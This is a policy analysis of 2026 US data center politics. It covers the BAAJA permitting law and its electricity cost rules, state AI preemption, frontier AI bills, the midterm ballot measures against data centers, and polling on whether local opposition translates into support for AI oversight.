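### Cost rules in exchange for faster construction

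The sponsors' deal included cost rules to address complaints about electricity bills and gave industry faster approvals for energy projects. Only the cost rules clearly owe much to voters' anger about data centers. Congress had already tried for decades to speed up permitting, and the House passed a narrower, industry-friendly permitting bill in 2025.

Both sides then used that anger to argue for their position on a much broader bill. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers, while some supporters claimed it wouldn't help the industry at all, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Heatmap News finds both accounts exaggerated.

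The law does much less about the other local complaints. It creates a program to give local governments technical advice about data centers, but Kircher and Cha find no protection in it against data centers' noise, air pollution or water use. Oregon's two Democratic senators wanted to ban data centers on public lands. Republicans blocked votes on a group of proposed amendments, and the Senate passed the bill without any from rank-and-file members, ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports.

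Congress may already be weakening the cost rules. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill by unanimous consent that would exempt data centers used mainly for internet access, telecommunications and similar services. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the House will probably vote on the bill on December 8 and that it would need a two-thirds majority to pass. The environmental law group Earthjustice says the exemption might extend to all cloud services and to data centers that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it calls the effect uncertain.

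On Earthjustice's broad reading of the exemption, a data center that served chatbot users might avoid the charges, while one that only trained models would have to pay them. Someone would then have to determine what each site mainly did. Electricity readings often can't show this, so a utility or FERC might ask the operator for evidence about its workload. Congress would have unintentionally created a reason to collect information that AI regulators want. Operators would also have a reason to describe training clusters as something else.

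### No condition on AI models

BAAJA does not appear to set conditions on AI models, the security of model weights or the use of compute. As introduced, the bill had seven titles, covering environmental review, clean water, endangered species, "project certainty", transmission, energy permitting and historic preservation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). The published accounts of later changes to the bill concern costs, landowners, tribes and preservation.

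The "project certainty" title could still affect future AI rules. It protects projects that hold federal permits from later changes to the permits' terms. Bookbinder reads it as shielding these projects from changes in any federal law and imposing large penalties on agencies that wrongly apply new requirements. If a data center got a federal wetlands permit in 2027 and an agency tried in 2029 to require all data center operators to register their chips, the owner could argue that its project was exempt.

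Courts may read the title more narrowly than Bookbinder, a determined critic who calls the bill a threat to democracy. A later Congress could also write an AI law that expressly applies to existing projects. Duties on developers are safer still because they don't depend on a permit for the building, which gives legislators another reason to regulate developers directly.

### Divisions in both parties

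Democrats disagreed about whether to make a deal before they took control of Congress in January. Some objected to changes in environmental law and in the authority of states and tribes. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* that others thought they could get no better deal under a Republican president. In the Senate, 15 Democrats voted for the bill, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. No Dirty Data Center Deal, a campaign against the bill, lists 21 members of the Democratic caucus who had voted to move it forward three days earlier, so some of them did not go on to vote for the bill.

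Supporters on the left wanted transmission lines to carry wind and solar power to cities. The climate group Evergreen Action titled its 2026 piece on the bill *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill*. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon replied that clean power doesn't help the climate if the same law increases the burning of fossil fuels. Bookbinder cites Rhodium's middle estimate that the bill would cut power-sector emissions by 3 percent in 2040, not counting the effects of its "project certainty" title. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada supported faster permitting in general but voted no because of the bill's effect on tribes.

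Republicans were more united, and only two in the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, voted no. In February, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a much stricter approach to electricity bills. The *GRID Act* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026) would require data centers that draw power from the grid to get a certificate from the Energy Department that they do not raise other customers' rates. The department would examine who paid for each site's infrastructure and how much the site added to peak demand.

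The bill needed Democratic votes in both chambers. If the 46 House Democrats who supported it had voted no, it would have lost 222 to 203. In the Senate, only 47 of its supporters were from outside the Democratic Party, and ending debate takes 60 votes.

### The China argument

During the September debate, Evans said the United States could either build enough power for data centers or depend on countries like China for its digital infrastructure (ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026)). Speaker Mike Johnson praised the ratepayer bill for protecting communities while keeping the country at the forefront of AI. Both supported the cost standard, so neither was defending unlimited construction at households' expense.

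The stronger version of the argument is about electricity. The United States leads China in advanced chips, but China adds far more generating capacity each year. If American companies can't power their chips, the United States loses some of the benefit of its lead. A strict limit on data center construction could then help China without making the world's frontier models any safer, because Chinese developers would still train their own.

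That is a serious objection to a long national moratorium, but a weaker one to local refusals, which often just move a project to another American site. Even a one-time loss of a tenth of American developers' compute would probably set them back by less than a month.

The argument also gives little reason to oppose conditions that barely slow construction. A company can report its chips and protect its model weights while it builds. Better protection would even help the United States keep its lead, since a rival that steals a finished model doesn't need the data center that trained it. The dispute over China should therefore be about how much delay a rule causes, but in Congress, China more often comes up as a reason to build faster in general.

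### Frontier AI bills in the same months

In the week of the ratepayer vote, more than 100 House Democrats urged Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress advanced meaningful AI safeguards, ABC News reports. The House passed the bill on electricity costs on September 16, which members expected to be their last day in Washington before the midterms. Congress has not since passed a comparable law on frontier models.

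The main safety bill before Congress has not become law either. Anthropic has been circulating its own confidential bill, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the organizations that evaluate models would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove in time, because the best evidence may come only after someone has begun to misuse the model.

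Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a stricter bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from deploying models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. The senators have thus proposed making the department a gatekeeper for both frontier models and data centers' effect on electricity rates. The two checks are in separate bills, so a data center could get its certificate regardless of what its tenants were training.

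| Measure | What it does | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BAAJA | Speeds up energy projects; makes large data centers pay more for transmission | Law since December 3 |
| Follow-up exemption | Spares some communications data centers from the new charges | Passed the Senate; House vote likely December 8 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Makes states consider a cost standard | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate |
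| GRID Act | Requires a certificate that a data center doesn't raise rates | Not law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Requires federal testing of the largest models | Not law |
| Anthropic's proposal | Lets the government ask a court to block a model | Draft under revision |

Legislators writing the cost bills could build on agencies that already regulate electricity rates, whereas a frontier AI law needs new definitions and expertise. Voters were also seeing higher electricity bills, while the worst harms from frontier models are still predictions. These differences would have existed without any local opposition, so the contrast in the table doesn't prove that data centers displaced AI safety on the agenda.

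### Federal override of state laws

Congress has also considered overriding state AI laws, which would affect oversight more directly than BAAJA does. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws regulating AI models and systems. The bill's definition of an AI system included hardware, so a company might have used the ban to challenge a rule written specifically for AI data centers. A general noise ordinance would probably have survived, because the ban spared laws that treated AI like comparable technologies. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

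Later federal efforts to override state AI laws have treated data centers separately. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. The draft was to leave alone state laws on AI compute and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Anthropic's leaked proposal would also override some state laws, but the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

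BAAJA and the ratepayer bill don't appear to override local zoning. The ratepayer bill expressly leaves the final decision on retail rates to the states. BAAJA reduces state authority in some areas, and a federal permit for a transmission line could help bring power to a site even if the neighboring state objects. But a county could still refuse the data center itself.

A federal law modeled on the executive order would therefore leave states most of their power over data centers but remove much of their power over the models inside. California could regulate a site's water use but might no longer be able to enforce SB 53. A state might try to use the exception by moving its AI rules into a permitting law. That probably wouldn't work for a duty to test models, since a court would consider what the rule regulates as well as where the legislature put it. A rule requiring chip counts for grid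 planning would be more likely to survive.

### Lost leverage or a useful precedent

The backlash may have used up attention and bargaining power that could have gone to AI safety. There is some evidence that it diverted attention, since in September the House found time for electricity costs but not for the safeguards that more than 100 Democrats wanted. However, a bill that passes 417 to 3 takes little floor time, and nothing suggests that Johnson would have scheduled an AI safety vote instead.

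Democrats also gave up bargaining power when they supplied the votes for BAAJA, because the industry now has its faster permits and no longer needs to trade anything for them. Siegel (2026) reports in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that in August, Heinrich planned to push his own data center energy rules if his party retook the Senate. His party won, and he still chose the deal he could get in 2026. Blum writes that any version was less likely to pass under Democratic control.

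Probably no one could have used this leverage to win safety conditions on frontier AI, though. The committees responsible for energy and the environment negotiated the bill, and the Democrats involved wanted transmission lines and cost protection. An AI safety condition would have been a new demand in a dispute about pipelines and endangered species, and it might have lost more votes than it gained.

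The other reading, that Congress showed it can place conditions on AI infrastructure, is correct but limited. The House committee singled out data centers for a special standard, two of the largest technology companies backed the bill anyway, and BAAJA then gave FERC binding instructions. Legislators who want to require chip registration can now cite this against the objection that Congress won't treat data centers differently from other large customers. However, the federal government has long had the power to set electricity charges, and companies can meet the condition by paying. A safety condition might require them to delay or abandon a model, so their support for the cost rules is weak evidence of how they would react to one.

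The follow-up exemption also suggests that such conditions may not last long. In an unrecorded vote, the Senate agreed to narrow this one before FERC had written any rules. Few people would notice if Congress quietly exempted a class of models from testing, because they would not see the effect in their bills.

AI safety advocates still have bargaining power because AI companies want one federal standard in place of many state laws, and Congress hasn't given it to them. Overriding those laws in exchange for federal testing and reporting would be a natural trade, and the committees handling it would at least be discussing AI models. Overriding them in exchange for data center cost rules would be a bad trade, because states can already write those rules themselves.

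## Whether opposition to data centers becomes support for AI oversight

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Several candidates who had called for pauses in construction were also elected governor. None of these votes was about frontier models, so the best evidence on whether opponents of data centers would support AI oversight comes from polls.

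### The local ballot measures

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

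The 41 measures differ in scope and legal force. Five were complete bans and 12 were partial ones, such as bans on large sites only. Three in Maine were six-month moratoria. Nine, including all seven in Illinois, were advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign against hyperscale data centers, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and that all ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. A charter is a city's basic law, and an Ohio council can't amend it without another public vote, so these bans should outlast most local moratoria. Some of these bans apply only to larger sites. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned only data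 centers using more than 25 megawatts, which still allows a site large enough to train a frontier model.

Accounts differ on how many states voted. Bonatesta lists ten for November 3: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ruddock says thirteen but links to Ballotpedia's list for the whole year, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026), which also includes six earlier votes and three due in December. That list included Michigan in April, and Clarksville, Arkansas, votes in December. Adding Michigan and Arkansas makes twelve, and one of the other early votes probably accounts for the thirteenth.

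In that April version, Ballotpedia listed only five measures for the entire year, so the movement grew very fast. The results still don't represent national opinion. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, puts the combined vote against data centers at 77 percent, well above the share of opponents in most national polls. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so opponents in those towns had already organized.

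### Candidates and Georgia's utility commission

Georgia's Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, regulates the state's electricity rates. Democrats won two of its seats in 2025 after campaigning on utility bills. In November they won a third seat, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. The commission can make data centers pay more for power and disclose more about their demand, but it has no authority over the AI models that run in them.

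The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have called for statewide pauses on data center construction. A bill like the one that Maine's current governor vetoed might therefore become law. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Ohio and Texas also promised moratoria. Ruddock describes the Texas position more narrowly, saying that Gina Hinojosa urged Governor Abbott to halt construction until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions.

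In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won. Brown might have won without the issue. Democrats did well almost everywhere, gaining a net of at least 262 state legislative seats, and Ruddock notes that voters also cared about grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. The local ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion on data centers because people voted on the issue directly.

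### What the AI industry's money achieved

Companies and investors spent money on the same elections through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

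The two networks fought hardest in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Leading the Future may have kept Bores out of Congress, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had a similar platform and also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, the most that groups linked to Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline", lost, as did most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, so its number of winners is a poor measure of its influence.

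Larger figures for wasted technology money mostly reflect spending by the crypto industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. About $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, including $64 million spent to stop Brown (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

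*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October, before the vote, that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the national rulebook it wants remains under consideration in Congress.

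### Three attitudes that polls can separate

Objecting to a nearby data center, distrusting AI in general, and wanting the government to test and limit frontier models are separate attitudes, though they may go together. Someone who works with AI every day could oppose a data center because of its noise, and someone who fears superintelligence could be content to live near one.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has the most useful data on opposition to data centers and support for AI regulation, because it asked about both in two surveys a few months apart. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on the second survey, of 1,320 adult citizens, conducted between June 16 and July 19, 2026. It found that 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. The share who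 expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was statistically unchanged at 39 percent, and the share who thought the government was doing "too little" to regulate AI was also unchanged, at 68 percent.

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October. The survey included the "too little" question about both AI and data centers.

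| Answer | Survey | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centers in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 69% | 54% |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Millman, October | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| Government does too little to regulate data centers | Millman, October | 78% | 88% | 69% |

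Neither survey's published results include a question about testing frontier models or limiting their training. "Regulating AI" could mean protecting children from chatbots, stopping deepfakes or saving jobs. In Annenberg's survey, the public was most pessimistic about AI's effect on privacy, children's safety online and employment. Support for more regulation is therefore only weak evidence of support for laws such as SB 53.

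The published results also don't show how many people gave both answers. If shares A and B of a group hold two views, the share that holds both is at least A + B − 100 percent and at most the smaller of the two. In Annenberg's survey, somewhere between 29 and 61 percent of adults both opposed a local data center and wanted more AI regulation. If the two views had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be

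0.61 × 0.68 ≈ 41 percent.

These figures don't show whether opponents of data centers are more likely than other people to want AI regulation. Annenberg or another pollster could settle this by publishing a table that compares support for regulation in the two groups.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Even if the dispute were turning people toward AI regulation, the 68 percent might not have risen noticeably along with opposition to data centers, because about two-thirds of the public already wanted more regulation. If the new opponents resembled everyone else, only about a third of them were left to persuade, and converting every one would have raised the national figure by 12 × 0.32 ≈ 4 points. A survey with a margin of error of 3.5 points could easily miss that increase.

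Other polls confirm that local opposition grew quickly, although its level depends on the question and sample. In February, *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) cited a Politico poll suggesting that data centers weren't unpopular nationwide. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports that in a Heatmap Pro survey, opposition to a project near the respondent's home rose from 42 to 71 percent in nine months. In late August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) also found that 51 percent thought new data centers were bad for the country. After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* (2026) put local opposition a little lower than most polls had over the summer.

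### Why people object

In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), half of opponents gave data centers' heavy use of resources as a reason, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise, and about one in five mentioned local quality of life.

For *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) surveyed 2,187 people through YouGov in March. More than 45 percent named electricity use as their main environmental concern, and 27 percent named water use. The question covered only environmental concerns, so it couldn't measure how many people were more worried about AI. Many respondents also had unsettled views. Forty-five percent weren't sure about a national ban, and about 10 percent of the sample supported both some kind of ban and a data center in their own county.

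The communications firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found that their attitudes to data centers reflected unease about AI, the power of large technology companies and who will share in the gains, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026).

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but, when asked about a data center, judge the AI industry as a whole. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than asking people for their reasons, since they may give a practical objection because it sounds more reasonable. But the institute's summary gives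 no effect sizes, so the difference could be modest.

Annenberg's figures, however, suggest that pessimism about AI is not the main cause of opposition to data centers. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of the heaviest users.

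Distrust of the companies could explain both results. In the October survey, 71 percent of Americans said they didn't trust big technology companies at all to develop data centers in society's interest, and even most daily AI users said the same. This distrust could lead people to support frontier AI laws, which place duties on a handful of large developers. But 59 percent also had no trust in the national government on data centers, and a federal AI regulator would have to overcome that distrust.

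### What changes people's minds

The AI Policy Institute, which does polling and research on AI policy, came closest to testing the link between data centers and AI safety when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. If a local data center came with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent would keep it out and 21 percent would allow it. With "safety guardrails" attached, 38 percent would keep it out and 47 percent would accept it (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026).

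Net support, meaning supporters minus opponents, therefore rose from −36 to +9, a swing of 45 points. Other conditions have had similar effects. *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026), from the environmental group Climate Power, found net support of −16 for data centers powered by fossil fuels and +25 for those with clean power, a swing of 41 points. The Rainey Center, which favors construction, moved net support by 37 points with a message about water and power and by 35 with one about blue-collar jobs. These results can't be ranked because the question formats differ too much, but they suggest that people support data centers more when a survey attaches almost any reassurance to them. The guardrails result is thus weak evidence that opponents have frontier models in mind.

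"Guardrails" is also a vague and appealing word. A voter could take it to mean outside testing of models or a filter that protects children. Guardrails won by 74 to 6 in a direct comparison with a data center "under no rules," but few people choose no rules when the alternative has some.

Companies have a cheaper way to win people over than changing their AI models. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoria softens when companies promise to pay for their electricity and reduce local environmental effects.

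None of these studies tested whether learning about the risks of frontier models leads data center opponents to support AI oversight, which is the step that matters most for oversight. An experiment could recruit people who oppose a local data center, tell a random half of them about those risks, and then ask everyone whether they support a specific law on model testing. It would cost little more than the polls that organizations already run every month.

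### The dispute among people worried about AI risk

Advocates of AI safety have long struggled to interest ordinary voters. In February, Climate Power found that AI ranked 30th among 40 issues by importance, although it was rising faster than any other. Opponents of data centers already attend public meetings and distrust the companies involved. Supporters of an alliance between the two groups think that some of these opponents will listen to warnings about frontier models, and that the rest will still add votes and bargaining power. Senator Sanders's moratorium bill follows this approach by combining local protections with federal approval of AI products.

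When Sanders announced the bill in March, some people who share his fear of superintelligence argued against it. Their first objection was that even a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would use the time to improve their algorithms. The growth rates used earlier roughly agree. If training compute didn't grow at all for a year while algorithms improved as before, developers would fall behind by

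12 × 1.61 / 3.40 ≈ 5.7 months.

A freeze on construction alone would usually cost less, since companies could keep filling existing buildings with new chips.

Some critics also fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities once the freeze ends, when developers could combine better algorithms with a backlog of new hardware. Others point out that slower competitors would catch up during the freeze, including developers who release their models for anyone to download.

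The critics worry more about reputation. They think many of the environmental complaints are wrong, especially those about water, and they don't want AI safety to depend on claims that an opponent can easily rebut. They also expect the industry's allies to describe any AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism in disguise. Every later proposal to track or limit compute would then have to overcome that association. They would rather brief legislators from both parties on biological weapons and nuclear deterrence, and work toward a treaty against superintelligence that inspectors could verify by monitoring data centers.

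The warning about weak claims is partly right, since an activist who treats local water shortages as a national problem will lose the argument. But Clark and colleagues' respondents were much more concerned about electricity than water, and good evidence supports the complaint about electricity bills in some regions. An AI safety group could join a campaign about bills without repeating false claims about water.

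Some critics of the AI industry oppose the alliance for the opposite reason. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" covers too many different technologies to be one thing. They write that protesters who treat it as a single autonomous threat repeat the story companies tell to make their products seem powerful and valuable. On this view, talk of existential risk draws attention away from pollution and exploitation that are already happening.

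The criticism that "AI" is a vague term is useful, since a law that doesn't specify which systems it covers will work badly. It applies less to frontier AI laws that use a compute threshold or a capability test, because those laws don't depend on "AI" naming a single technology. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores also counts against the claim that fear of AI serves the industry, since its donors evidently thought it was worth $8.1 million to defeat a politician who took the risks seriously.

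### Is opposition to data centers partisan?

Public opposition to data centers clearly crosses party lines. In Annenberg's survey, 54 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. The parties differed less on that question (15 points) than on AI regulation (22 points), although the October survey found gaps of about the same size on both. The Rainey Center found that voters trusted Democrats and Republicans equally on data centers, at 38 percent each. The Ohio towns that voted for bans include Urbana, Piqua and Upper Sandusky, all in counties that Trump won easily in 2024.

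Senator Hawley, a conservative Republican, has backed both a data center moratorium and federal testing of the largest models. He introduced his testing bill five months before his bill on data centers' electricity costs, so he isn't an example of someone who came to AI safety through data centers. He is also unusual in his party, as the Senate vote on the permitting act showed.

The warning about partisanship applies much more to the Sanders bill, which had only Democratic sponsors in the House, than to the issue of data centers itself. The November campaigns could make the issue more partisan, since Democratic candidates attacked Republicans for being too close to data centers and then won. Republican officials might respond by competing for the same voters, as Governor Abbott seemed to do when he ordered his audit, or by defending the industry more firmly. Annenberg's published results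 don't include spring figures by party, so they can't show whether the gap between the parties is widening.

There is little sign yet that the moratorium campaign has damaged support for AI rules. Annenberg's "too little" figure stayed at 68 percent in the months after Sanders introduced his bill. But the critics worry mainly about legislators and officials, whom these polls don't cover. A Republican committee chair could refuse to hear a chip-reporting bill because he associates it with Sanders, even if his voters would like it.

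### What the two movements have done together

AI safety and environmental groups do not appear to be running a prominent joint campaign. The organizers behind the November measures mostly had local aims. Jamil Davis, who works for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on doors. Mahoney traces much of the movement to groups in Memphis that fought pollution from xAI's data center and wanted a say in whether such sites get built. AI safety groups have put their money into polls and into candidates such as Bores.

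The two sets of concerns appear together more often at protests. Luccioni and LaCroix describe posters that show killer robots alongside figures for chatbots' water use. They also report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam, and that vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

Funding is another obstacle. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First and needs a great deal of computing power. Clark and colleagues report that the company pays $15 billion a year to use SpaceX's data centers. Anthropic also belongs to the trade group that preferred Governor Hochul's moratorium to the stricter bill. Safety groups that depend on such donors will find it hard to campaign against construction, and residents may doubt their motives if they try.

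Environmental groups and AI safety groups could cooperate to get information about data centers without agreeing on whether to build them. Environmental groups want better data on electricity use, and AI safety groups want to know how many AI chips each site contains. Both could ask for these figures in public comments on the proposed federal survey of data centers.
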